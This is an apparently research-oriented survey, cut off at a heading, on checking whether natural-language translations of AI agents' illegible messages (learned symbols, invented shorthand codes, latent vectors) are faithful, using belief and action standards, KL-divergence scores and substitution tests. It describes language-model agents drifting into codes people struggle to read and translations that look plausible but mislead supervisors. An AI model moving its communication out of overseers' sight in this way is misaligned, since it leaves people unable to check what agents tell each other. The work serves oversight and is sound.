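# Testing whether natural-language translations of agent messages are faithful

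## Agent messages, their translations, and why checking them is hard

AI agents that work on a task together tell one another what they have found and what to do next. Most systems built on large language models use ordinary sentences for this, and *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) counts readability for people among the main advantages. Some agents, though, exchange messages that people cannot read. To follow such an exchange, a person needs a translation into natural language and some reason to believe it. Researchers have tried several ways to check these translations, all of which have to work around the fact that nobody can read the original.

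The *sender* is the agent that produces a message, and the *receiver* is the agent that acts on it. A *code message* is one that people cannot read directly. A *translator* is anything that turns a code message into natural language, and it may be a dictionary, a trained model or a prompted language model.

### What agents send each other

Learned symbols have the longest research history. They usually come out of a *referential game*, in which the sender sees a picture and emits a string of symbols, and the receiver has to pick that picture out of a line-up. The symbols start out meaningless. Training rewards the pair when the receiver picks correctly, and over many rounds the two settle on some usage. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of this kind on photographs, with 64 symbols and messages of six symbols plus an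 end marker. Faced with ten pictures, the receivers chose the right one between 70 and 80 percent of the time, depending on how closely the wrong pictures resembled the right one. For a photograph that a human annotator captioned "A white table with a laptop and another monitor", one sender produced

s13 s60 s44 s40 s40 s40 s32

and learning to read that string would probably not help much with the next pair of agents. When the researchers retrained agents from different random starting points and translated their messages about the same test images, the quality of the translations was nearly uncorrelated from one pair to another. They took this as a sign that each pair had developed its own protocol.

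Learned symbols can also look like words. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, described a way to push agents towards messages with the statistics of English, and warned that the word "red" in such a protocol may not refer to red. A misleading word is arguably worse than an opaque symbol like s13, because readers may think they understand it.

Agents built on large language models begin with English and can drift away from it. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, set up a fictional emergency in which one agent watches a sick alien and another holds the treatment manual. Every character they send uses up one second of the time available. With a budget of 2,000 characters the agents carried on in English. With 150 characters, and a channel in which they could discuss their conventions between rounds, agents running on Claude Opus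 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often invented codes. One GPT-5.4 message read

@L12gA

and it stood for an instruction to play a gentle, sustained tone at all six faces of the (cube-shaped) alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left, and then wait for its hum to settle. In a different run, agents using Opus 4.7 wrote "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" for the same procedure. Knowing the answer, one can guess that L is left and g is gentle. Without it, the researchers argue, most people would struggle, although this is their judgement and they did not test it on readers. Nobody had asked these agents to hide anything, and the game was fully cooperative. The weaker open-weight models in the study, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, stayed close to English under the same pressure and mostly failed the task.

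Finally, agents can communicate without words. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, or *vectors*, and converts them to text only at the last step. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one agent plan a simulated household task for another to carry out. Instead of the words of the plan, they passed the acting agent the vectors that the planner's last layer held just before it chose each word. They then trained a planner to directly produce a much shorter message, which conveyed a whole plan in eight vectors. Printing these messages isn't useful, since each vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of decimals.

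Speed is a large part of the appeal of passing vectors between models instead of text. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) used a small trained network to feed one model's cache (the intermediate results it stores as it reads) into another model. On one benchmark, a question took 445 milliseconds this way, with the first model writing no text, against 1,596 when it wrote out its analysis for the second. Accuracy was also a few percent higher than with text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen such methods with a cut-off in July 2026, lists as a drawback that people need extra tools to interpret the vectors. A better task score also doesn't establish what the vectors contributed. In the controlled comparisons in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), similar overall gains came from quite different mechanisms.

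Liu also estimates that a single word-piece chosen from a model's vocabulary carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while one vector has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. The receiver may use only a tiny part of that capacity. Still, a one-sentence translation of a vector will almost certainly leave something out, so it is more useful to ask whether the translation keeps the information one cares about than whether it is complete.

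### Nobody to ask and nothing to compare with

Translators for these codes already exist. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection without colliding, and coordinate by exchanging vectors of 64 numbers. They recorded close to 400 games between pairs of people, with more than 2,000 typed messages, and built a dictionary that matches each vector to a phrase the people had used. Levy and colleagues instead trained a translation model on agent messages and unpaired English picture captions. The model learned by translating back and forth between the two. For shorthand, the obvious approach is to give a log to a capable language model and ask what the codes mean.

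The standard ways to check a translation between human languages are to ask somebody who speaks both, or to compare it with a *reference translation* written by a competent human. The comparison typically uses an automatic score such as BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that the two texts share. Both methods ultimately depend on a bilingual person, and as Andreas and colleagues point out, nobody speaks both English and the private code of two neural networks. They add that even a human phrase and an agent message from the same situation are not necessarily translations of each other, because the human and the agent may have chosen to communicate different things about it.

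Even when the receiver is a language model, its explanation of a message is one more translation, and nothing guarantees that it matches whatever drove the receiver's action. Such agents might seem to qualify as bilinguals, and *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models often understand such protocols better than people do. An outside model that learns a code from logs has a harder job. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues swapped new agents into established teams and let them see earlier messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the team had fixed its conventions. The newcomers often asked what a code meant. The more history they had seen, the less they asked about codes with recognisable parts, such as "12s" for 12 seconds, but the rate of questions did not fall for codes with no parts, such as "P4".

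A few cases have something close to a reference. In the alien game, the agents' discussions between rounds are a partial codebook in English, though agents may later use a code in ways they never agreed on. In the uncompressed version of the household system, the planner also generates its plan in words, and one could compare a translation of the vectors with that plan. But Du and colleagues built the channel on the premise that the vectors carry more than the words, so a translation that recovered the extra content would score lower for including it. The eight-vector version has no accompanying text.

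Levy and colleagues used human captions as stand-ins for reference translations. Each photograph in their collection comes with five captions, and they scored every translation against the closest one. The best of their four game types reached a BLEU score of 9.2 out of 100, and the worst 6.1. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the trained messages do carry some information about the pictures that the translator can recover. For comparison, the researchers ran the same method on Chinese captions, which scored 5.7.

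The score settles little, as that last number shows. The method did slightly worse on Chinese, a full human language with a great deal to translate, than on strings of six symbols, though it also had fewer Chinese captions to learn from. It translated a Chinese caption about two zebras strolling across a grassland as a herd of elephants walking across a green field, an error that anyone who reads Chinese will catch at once. It translated the string beginning s13 s60 as "A table with a laptop and a mouse", where the caption has a monitor. The researchers suspect that their translator added the mouse to fill the sentence out to the usual length of a caption. They may well be right, but nobody can read the symbols to check.

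A deeper problem with using captions as references is that the message, unlike the caption, may not describe the picture. In one of the games, every wrong picture showed the same category of object as the right one, such as giraffes, so naming the object was useless. Levy and colleagues hypothesise that agents in this game signalled things like camera angle, background or the size of the object. Yet one translation from it, "Two men are playing a video game together", matches the human caption word for word, though it comes from a selection of high scorers and is not typical. If the hypothesis holds for that message, the translation got a perfect score for describing something the sender never mentioned.

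### Faithful and plausible

A translation is *faithful* when it preserves a stated property of the original message, such as the belief or action it produces in a receiver, and *plausible* when it seems sensible in context. Many translations are both, but a translation can easily be one without the other.

Andreas and colleagues note that two cars at an intersection could coordinate by reporting exact coordinates at every step or by announcing only when they enter and leave. Suppose the cars report coordinates, but people in the same position mostly type something like "going in now". A translator that picks the phrase people use most often in that situation will translate the vector as "going in now". The phrase is fluent, fits the scene and is true, but it omits the car's location, which is all the vector was meant to convey. A reader would therefore misunderstand how the cars coordinate.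 If a car then stalled halfway across, the reader would expect the other car not to know. Andreas and colleagues raise this objection to choosing the most frequent phrase, and it is part of why they matched messages by the beliefs they induce.

Close reading will not show that a translation is faithful, especially when a fluent language model wrote it, because the model's mistakes tend to read as smoothly as the rest of its output. Translations therefore have to be tested by their effects, and there are three main ways to do this. A *substitution test* gives the receiver the translation in place of the original message and compares what it does in each case. A *round-trip test* translates a message into natural language, has a *back-translator* turn the result into a code message again, and compares that with the original. A *reader-prediction test* measures how well people who have read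 the translation can say what the sender saw or what the receiver will do.

### A warehouse with four translators

In real systems nobody knows the true meaning of a code message, so it is hard to tell whether a test has given the right answer. An invented case with a known key avoids this problem.

Two agents work in a warehouse. A scout sees which loading dock is free (north or south) and whether the next crate is fragile or sturdy. All four combinations are equally likely. The scout sends one of four codes to a loader, which sees neither the docks nor the crate's label. The loader acts on the code, picking a dock and a driving speed immediately and a shelf later, when it stores the crate.

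| Code | What the scout saw | Dock | Speed | Shelf, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | north free, crate fragile | north | slow | top |
| K2 | north free, crate sturdy | north | fast | lower |
| K3 | south free, crate fragile | south | slow | top |
| K4 | south free, crate sturdy | south | fast | lower |

The loader also understands English and applies the same rules to it. It drives slowly if a message says that the crate is fragile or the floor is wet, and fast otherwise. It puts the crate on the top shelf if the message says the crate is fragile, and on the lower shelf otherwise.

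Now suppose that a supervisor who cannot read the codes has a choice of four translators.

| Code | Translator A | Translator B | Translator C | Translator D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | North dock is free, crate is fragile | North dock is free | South dock is free, crate is sturdy | North dock is free, the floor is wet |
| K2 | North dock is free, crate is sturdy | North dock is free | South dock is free, crate is fragile | North dock is free, the floor is dry |
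| K3 | South dock is free, crate is fragile | South dock is free | North dock is free, crate is sturdy | South dock is free, the floor is wet |
| K4 | South dock is free, crate is sturdy | South dock is free | North dock is free, crate is fragile | South dock is free, the floor is dry |

Translator A is accurate. B names the right dock but omits the crate, so it gives K1 and K2 the same translation, and does the same with K3 and K4. C always states the opposite of both facts. D gets the dock right but translates "fragile" as "the floor is wet" and "sturdy" as "the floor is dry". The scout does not look at the floor and none of the codes refers to it, so D is right about the floor only by chance. All of these translations are plausible in a warehouse, and a supervisor who saw only one translator's column would have no reason to question any of them.

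## Deciding what the translation must preserve

Translators B and D are both worse than A, but a supervisor might still have to choose between them. B omits the crate, and D gets the loader to drive at the right speed by making up the state of the floor. A supervisor who mainly wants the crates driven carefully would pick D, while one who wants to know what the scout saw would probably pick B, which at least contains nothing made up. The result of a test depends on whether it compares what the loader does or what a reader learns about the scout, so whoever runs it has to decide first what "the same meaning" covers.

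### Belief and action

Andreas and colleagues distinguish two standards. Under the *belief standard*, a translation has the same meaning as the original if it gives the receiver the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Under the *action standard*, it has the same meaning if it leads the receiver to act in the same way. (They call the two "semantic" and "pragmatic".)

Their example of how the standards can conflict involves three shapes and two languages. The hexagon and a shape with few sides are large, and another many-sided shape is small. One language has a separate name for each shape, including "hexagon". The other has only two words, "few" for the few-sided shape and "many" for the other two. The sender sees one of the shapes and names it, and the receiver then pulls a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. Two speakers of the richer language can win every round. Two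 speakers of the poorer one can win at most two rounds in three, since "many" covers both a large shape and a small one.

Now a translator has to turn "hexagon" into the poorer language. The belief standard favours "many", which leaves the receiver undecided between the hexagon and one other shape. The action standard favours "few", because only that word guarantees that the receiver pulls the large lever. The receiver then acts correctly but falsely believes that the target is the few-sided shape. If the receiver treats "many" as a cue for the small lever, the translator that uses "few" for the hexagon wins every round, and the one that uses "many" wins two in three.

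Translator D has the same fault. If only the dock and the speed count as the action, its translations produce the same actions as the originals for all four codes. But the false belief affects the choice of shelf, and the loader puts a fragile crate on the lower level because nobody told it the crate was fragile. If the supervisor had counted the shelf as part of the action, D would have failed on K1 and K3.

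Andreas and colleagues chose the belief standard because they wanted to help people form true beliefs about how the agents work. I think the same reasoning applies to anyone who reads translations to supervise agents. The action standard is still the natural choice when the translator only has to let a person stand in for one of the agents. It also fits messages that are simply orders, such as the GPT-5.4 shorthand for playing a tone to the alien, because what the sender has to convey is more or less the action itself. Actions are also easy to record, whereas beliefs have to be inferred.

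### Measuring a difference in belief

To apply the belief standard, one needs a way to calculate what a message leads a receiver to believe. Write $s$ for the sender's situation, $r$ for whatever the receiver can see for itself, and $m$ for the message. Andreas and colleagues define the belief as the probability of each possible situation, given the message and what the receiver sees:

$$\beta(m,r) = p(s \mid m, r) = \frac{p(m \mid s)\,p(s,r)}{\sum_{s'} p(m \mid s')\,p(s',r)}$$

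The numerator multiplies the situation's prior probability by the probability that senders produce this message in it. The denominator sums that product over all possible situations, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the shapes game the receiver sees nothing useful, so $r$ drops out. If the three shapes are equally likely, each has a prior probability of 1/3. Speakers of the poorer language always say "many" for two of the shapes and never for the third, so after hearing "many" the receiver assigns probability 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2, to each of those two and zero to the third.

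The next step is to compare the belief after the original with the belief after the translation. The usual tool is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how badly one set of probabilities, $Q$, serves as a substitute for another, $P$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_s P(s)\,\ln\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

$P$ is the receiver's belief after the original message, and $Q$ is its belief after the translation. The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere and grows as they differ more. "Hexagon" makes the receiver certain that the shape is a hexagon. "Many" gives the hexagon a probability of 1/2, so the divergence is ln(1 ÷ ½) = ln 2, or about 0.69. "Few" gives the hexagon a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite.

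The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters because a translation that omits something has a finite divergence, while one that rules out something the original left open has an infinite divergence. Invented detail can also rule things out. If a speaker says "many" and the translator writes "hexagon", the translation may well be true, but its divergence is infinite because it excludes a shape that the original allowed. The mouse that Levy and colleagues' translator added to the laptop would be the same kind of error, assuming the message left open whether there was a mouse.

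The final score, $q$, averages the divergence over the situations in which the agents use the message:

$$q(m,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D_{KL}\big(\beta(m,r)\,\|\,\beta(t,r)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $t$ is the candidate translation, and the best translation is the one with the lowest $q$. The formula in *Translating Neuralese* averages over situations in which speakers might produce both the original and the candidate. Nobody says "few" about a hexagon, so for that pair there is nothing to average and $q$ is undefined. The paper's text instead describes an average over contexts where the original is likely, and on that reading "few" scores infinity, as it should.

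This could matter to anyone who implements the method. The formula's computational version weights each situation by the chance that both messages occur in it, then rescales only by how common the candidate is overall. Suppose speakers of the poorer language use the wrong word 1 percent of the time. The printed formula then gives about 0.05 for "few" and 0.35 for "many", so the false translation, "few", gets the better (lower) score because it rarely occurs with the hexagon. If we instead average over the situations where the original occurs, "few" gets about 4.6 and "many" about 0.70. I use that version in what follows.

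These are the warehouse translators' results for code K1, and by symmetry for the other three codes. I assume that a reader takes the sentences literally and sees no connection between the floor and the crate.

| Translator | Belief after reading the translation of K1 | $q$, dock and crate only | $q$, with the floor included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | north free, crate fragile | 0 | 0 |
| B | north free, crate unknown | 0.69 | 0.69 |
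| C | south free, crate sturdy | infinite | infinite |
| D | north free, crate unknown, floor wet | 0.69 | infinite |

If the list of possible situations covers only docks and crates, B and D get the same score, since both leave the reader uncertain about the crate. D's invented detail affects its score only if the list also includes the state of the floor. A low score is therefore only as reliable as the list, and whoever draws up the list has to anticipate what a translator might make up.

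Andreas and colleagues could largely avoid this difficulty because the rules of their games fix the possible situations. They trained one network to imitate how the agents choose vectors in each situation and another, on records of human play, to predict which phrases people use. They then drew random situations and used them to estimate the divergence for every phrase in the inventory. For agents that debug software or negotiate a contract, nobody can list the possible situations or their probabilities. The realistic substitute is probably a fixed set of questions about what the sender knew, written before anyone sees the translations.

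### What a matching belief guarantees

One might worry that a translator built to preserve beliefs would be bad at getting things done, as "many" was for the hexagon. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the sender sends one message and the receiver takes one action, and that the receiver is rational, in the sense that it picks the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. If every translation has a score of at most $D$, then

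$$\text{reward with translations} \;\geq\; \text{reward with originals} - \sqrt{2D}$$

Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities the two beliefs assign to any event differ by at most $\delta = \sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the beliefs. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward of any given action also differs by at most $\delta$. The action that was best under the original belief therefore has an expected reward at most $\delta$ lower under the translated one. The receiver picks an action that is at least as good under the translated belief, but its expected reward may be another $\delta$ lower under the original belief. The total loss is at most $2\delta = \sqrt{2D}$.

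With $D = 0.02$ the receiver loses at most 0.2. A translation scores 0.02 if it leaves the reader 98 percent sure of something the original made certain, so this is already a very good translation. At $D = 0.5$ the bound reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, and beyond that it places no useful limit on the loss. Leaving out a single fifty-fifty fact gives $D = 0.69$. So the guarantee doesn't cover "many" as a translation of "hexagon", or anything translator B produces, even though the actual loss in the shapes game is only one round in three. I think the result is reassuring about nearly perfect translations but can't be used to certify a typical one.

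The guarantee also doesn't hold in reverse, since "few" loses the players no reward but has an infinite score. The researchers note that the rationality assumption is fairly mild, because the agents may use a poor code as long as the receiver makes the best of it. They also stress that the result concerns idealised games. In their driving game, where the assumptions fail, belief matching still earned slightly more reward than picking the phrase people use most often, and its advantage was larger when a listener had to guess the sender's situation.

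A second result applies when people play in different ways. Suppose some drivers report coordinates, others announce when they enter the intersection, and the two groups share no phrases. If one group's phrases match the agents' messages exactly, with $q = 0$, and the other group's do not, then the translator will choose phrases only from the matching group, however few people belong to it. This follows from the definition, because no score can be below zero. Choosing the most frequent phrase does not guarantee this. It could even pair "not sure" with "yes", as in an example from a talk on this work where speakers react differently to the same formula.

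The result requires that someone in the records plays the way the agents do. If nobody does, the method still returns the closest phrase, and readers can't distinguish it from any other dictionary entry unless they see its score.

### Which receiver, and which situations

Both standards refer to "the receiver", and the verdict can depend on which receiver is chosen. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had pairs of simple agents develop a code from scratch. The sender saw one of two states and sent a signal, and the receiver picked one of two actions. The sender never saw that action, and both agents learned only whether it earned a reward. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned the maximum reward across 1,000 repetitions of the experiment. But if the sender had received its own signal, it would have taken the same action as the receiver in only 49 percent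 of rounds.

The average does not show that sender and receiver agreed on the signals practically always in about 40 percent of the repetitions and practically never in another 40 percent. The pairs that practically never agreed used the signals in exactly opposite ways and did just as well. When a third agent joined, the groups averaged only 0.80 of the maximum reward after another 10,000 rounds, and the failures came from the pairs that had misunderstood each other. Groups of three agents that mixed freely from the start almost never had this problem.

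For a mismatched pair, a translator could correctly describe what the receiver will do with a signal but be wrong about what the sender would do with it. A tester who substitutes a copy of the sender for the receiver would then reject a translation that is right about the real receiver. Larger models also differ in how well they interpret messages. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) measured how often several language models misinterpreted messages. Nemotron did worst on every dataset, but the best model varied, and on one dataset it was Mistral, which was second worst overall. A translation that works for one receiving model therefore needs checking again when someone swaps in another.

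The range of situations matters for a similar reason. Two readings of a code can agree on everything that has happened so far and differ later. Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, studied this with invented vocabularies whose true meanings they knew, such as "ZUMU" for red and moving fast. A scripted learner saw which words a speaker used for some of 32 possible scenes, and accepted a translation once it correctly predicted the speaker's words for a few new scenes. In simulations with a speaker that never made mistakes, the learner accepted at least one wrong translation in 12 of 50 runs when it picked the test scenes at random. In one run with random scenes, it translated ZUMU as "red triangle". When it picked scenes on which the remaining candidate translations disagreed, and retested unresolved words under a stricter rule, it accepted no wrong translations in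 50 runs.

There were only thirty-two scenes, and the learner could request any of them, whereas a tester of real agents often has only logs. But the lesson still seems to apply to defining "same meaning". The definition should specify situations that distinguish the likely mistakes from the truth. For translator D, that means including a fragile crate on a dry floor. If the warehouse floor were wet whenever a crate was fragile, testing would never reveal D's mistake.

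### Scoring against outside text

Researchers often skip all this and score the translation against outside text. Levy and colleagues, for example, scored translations against captions in their picture games. They also used CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. The games differed in how the ten candidate pictures were chosen, and the table gives the results for each.

| Wrong pictures | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU against captions | CLIP score |
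|---|---|---|---|
| Same category as the right one | 70.5% | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Related category | 77.4% | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Drawn at random | 80.2% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| (Untrained agents) | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Human captions get a CLIP score of 0.29, so the translations close between a fifth and a third of the gap between the untrained agents' score and the human score. The standard errors are around 0.02, so the four games are indistinguishable by CLIP score. The game in which the agents communicated least successfully has the second-highest BLEU score. Four games are too few to establish much, but they show no sign that better caption scores go with messages that work better.

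There is a good reason not to expect one. A caption describes a picture on its own, while the receiver has to tell it apart from the others. Suppose the translation is "a giraffe standing in a field" and the original message let the receiver pick out the right picture with certainty. If only one of the ten pictures shows a giraffe, the translation identifies it as well, and $q$ is 0. If all ten show giraffes in fields, the receiver is left with ten equally likely candidates, and $q$ is ln 10, or about 2.3. The caption is the same in both cases, and so is the BLEU score.

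A translation can also match the caption by using information in the message that the receiver ignores. The sender and receiver in these games shared a vision network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so traces of "giraffe" could plausibly end up in the symbols even when every candidate is a giraffe. A translator that picks up those traces will produce a caption-like sentence that is true of the picture but reveals little about how the agents solved the task. Conversely, a correct translation such as "seen from below, small, off to the left" will score close to zero, because people rarely write captions like that.

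The untrained agents are also a rather weak comparison. Captions of unrelated pictures share many phrases ("a man riding a", "sitting on top of"), so any translator that produces fluent captions will score some points. A stricter control would score each translation against the captions of a different picture. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds this control would be evidence that the message contributed something.

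*Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) studies whether training a model on agents' codes helps it learn human languages later. It reports that the ease of translating a code into captions predicted this benefit well for Hebrew, with a correlation of 0.83, against 0.74 for the agents' success in their game. Caption scores are therefore useful for choosing training data, but they don't show that any particular translation is faithful.

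Some later work scores translations by their effect. In the small experiment in the UniReps paper *Neural Babel*, a sender sees five objects, some of them selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and sends a vector of 12 numbers. The receiver has to identify the selected objects and does so correctly 99.6 percent of the time. A separate network translates the vector into a rule in words. The translated rule was identical to the true one in 38.2 percent of cases and selected the same objects in 43.2 percent, which is the more relevant figure for the game. Most of the failures were outputs that didn't make sense as rules. Only 61 percent of the outputs made sense, and 70.8 percent of those selected the right objects.

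This is closer to the action standard than a caption score is, but it still has the problem of limited situations. Two different rules can easily select the same objects from one set of five and different objects from the next, so the 43.2 percent includes some translations that were right by luck. The experiment also compares the translated rule with the true rule rather than with the receiver's own choices. The difference is negligible with a receiver this accurate, but it would matter for agents that make mistakes.

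Research on translation between human languages has been moving in the same direction, even though bilingual judges are available there. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) puts a translation system between groups of language-model players that use different languages and examines the outcome of the game. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, argue that the usual metrics measure fidelity sentence by sentence and do not measure whether the conversation succeeds. For learned codes, Levy and colleagues propose as future work having the receiver judge how much of the original message survives translation into English and back.

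## Checking first that the message changes what the receiver does

Scoring a translation by its effect on the receiver only makes sense if the original message had an effect. Suppose the warehouse loader has cameras, so it sees the free dock and the crate's label and ignores the scout. After K1 it drives slowly to the north dock. It does the same after the translations from A, B and D, and after C's "South dock is free, crate is sturdy". A substitution test would give all four translators a perfect score, even though C is wrong about both the dock and the crate.

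Real agents often have overlapping information, so a message can easily fail to change what the receiver does, and no one may notice. Checking for this requires only the original messages and the receiver, so a tester can do it before any translator exists.

### Signaling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two aspects of communication. An agent shows *positive signaling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and *positive listening* if another agent's messages change its behaviour. A translation can be right about the sender as long as there is positive signaling, but a substitution test also requires positive listening.

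Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to send informative messages that nobody uses. They trained two agents on a game in which each picks an action and a table of payoffs determines their rewards. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see them and send a symbol before acting. After training, an agent's symbol helped to predict its own next action. The researchers measured this with *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help to predict another. In the smallest game it was about 0.19, compared with 0.001 for random symbols. Someone reading the logs would have concluded that the agents were announcing their moves.

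The announcements had almost no effect. When the researchers varied the symbol and held everything else fixed, its influence on the other agent was within 2 percent of the minimum in 89 percent of the smallest games and in over 99 percent of the largest. They also trained agents with every message replaced by a random symbol before it arrived, so no message could help. The mutual information between an agent's own symbol and its next action barely changed (0.198, against 0.202 with the channel intact).

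This happened because one network chose both the action and the symbol, so the way it sorted situations by action carried over to the symbols. With separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028. The receiver also had little to gain from the symbol, because it could already predict the other agent's move about as well from the payoff table. Agents built on language models typically use one network for both messages and actions too, so their messages may well reflect their plans whether or not the receiver uses them.

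### Measuring influence

To measure listening, one has to change the message and see what happens. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influencing one another and needed a number for it. They compared the receiver's action probabilities after the actual message with its average probabilities over the messages that the sender might have sent instead:

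$$c(m,r) = D_{KL}\Big(p(a \mid m, r)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{m'} p(a \mid m', r)\,p(m' \mid r)\Big)$$

$a$ is the receiver's action, and $r$ is again what the receiver itself sees. This is the belief standard's KL divergence, applied to actions. Lowe and colleagues call its average over possible messages the *causal influence of communication*.

The table gives the influence of the scout's codes on three versions of the loader, counting dock and speed together as the action. Each loader relies more on its own cameras than on the scout.

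| Loader | Repeats its action after the same code | Repeats its action after one of the other three codes | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees neither dock nor crate | 100% | 0% | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Sees the docks only | 100% | 33% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Sees the docks and the crate | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The second loader knows that the north dock is free, so only K1 and K2 are possible, and the code settles one fifty-fifty question about the crate. (Anyone comparing results with those of Lowe and colleagues should know that their reported minimum is 1.39 for four symbols, not zero as their formula implies. The excess is exactly ln 4, and their code probably added a constant.)

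Holding $r$ fixed matters because pooling situations can hide the message's effect on the receiver. Lowe and colleagues describe an agent that always announces its move truthfully to a partner that always plays the best reply. The best reply to a given announcement depends on that round's payoffs, so over many rounds each announcement precedes each reply equally often. The pooled statistics show no connection between announcements and replies, although the partner uses the announcement every round.

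An agent's influence also varies over time. In the experiments by Jaques and colleagues, it exceeded the agent's own average on fewer than 10 percent of time steps, so a random sample of messages will contain many that changed very little. Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019), in *Mastering emergent language*, paired a new agent with a trained guide that sent it two-symbol messages in a simulated room. The guide's influence tended to fall as the learner mastered its task. When the researchers sent their own messages to learners from the point where influence was highest, the learners took the expected action 76 percent of the time on one task and 72 percent on another. So a receiver doesn't always follow messages even when their influence is at its peak, and a check on an early version of a receiver is weak evidence about a later one.

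### What a vector message contributes

With four codes, one can try every alternative. Vector messages have no such list, so a tester needs a few well-chosen *control messages*. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu did this for LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one language model work in sequence and each passes its cache to the next. They intervened just before the message reached the receiver and compared four settings:

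- the *current-example* message, which the sender produced for the problem at hand
- an *other-example* message of similar length, which the same sender produced for a different problem in the same test set
- a *self-generated* message, which the receiver produced through the same channel with a matched amount of computation
- no message

They built five measures from these settings.

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
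|---|---|---|
| Positive signaling | The message and a fact about the sender | Whether one can decode from the message if the sender's own answer was right |
| Positive listening | Current example and no message | Whether having a message changes the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence | Current example and other example | Whether the receiver's predictions depend on which problem the message concerns |
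| Content-attributable gain | Current example and other example | How much accuracy comes from content about this problem |
| Self-substitution gap | Current example and self-generated | How much accuracy a separate sender adds |

Listening here covers only whether a message is present, which is narrower than the definition by Lowe and colleagues. For testing translations, the important comparison is between the message from the current example and the message from another example, because the latter has the right form but the wrong content.

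Zhang and Emu tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The gain from having the channel equals the effect of an other-example message plus the content-attributable gain, because the accuracy with the other-example message cancels out. All effects are in percentage points, and the sum in the last row is off by 0.01 because of rounding.

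| Benchmark | Model | Problems × runs | Overall effect | Other-example effect | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

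On GSM8K, the 4B model gave 3 fewer correct answers in 300 attempts with the channel on than with it off. With a message about the wrong problem, it gave 18.5 fewer than with the channel off, and with the right message it gave 15.5 more than with the wrong one. (The counts include halves because the researchers averaged over four wrong messages per attempt.) The 95 percent confidence intervals for the 18.5 loss and the 15.5 gain both exclude zero. Someone who only switched the channel on and off would have seen a difference of one percentage point and might have dropped these situations as irrelevant, although the content of the message mattered.

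On MATH-500, the same model gained 9 correct answers in 60 attempts, but 5 of them also appeared when the message concerned a different problem. A translation of what the message says about the problem could be expected to account for only the other 4. Those 4 answers are a gain of 6.67 points, and even that is uncertain, with an interval from 0.42 to 12.50.

Both components changed sign for the 8B model on GSM8K, where a message about the wrong problem seemed to help more than one about the right problem. But 2.29 points is fewer than 3 answers in 120 attempts, too few to support a conclusion about larger models. Zhang and Emu caution that an interval crossing zero shows neither the direction of an effect nor that the effect is negligible. They had set a margin of one point on either side of zero for calling an effect negligible, and none of the intervals they plotted for the last two measures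 fits inside it.

Comparing the sender's message with one the receiver generates itself helps decide whether a second agent is worth running. On GSM8K the 4B model did 2 points better with its own message than with the sender's, though the interval includes zero. On MATH-500 the 8B model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own, with an interval from 2.5 to 20. Testing a translation doesn't require this comparison, because a translation can be faithful to a message that the receiver could have written itself.

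A larger study of the same system, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), suggests that the GSM8K effects are mostly small. It used 500 problems and five runs per setting. For the 4B model, accuracy was 1.52 points higher with the right message than with a mismatched one. For the 8B model, the difference was 0.00, with a 90 percent interval of about one point either way. The two studies used different problems, so their numbers need not match. The 8B model got about 94 percent right with either message, so a substitution test on those problems would probably pass any translator that didn't confuse the model.

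### Choosing controls that don't mislead

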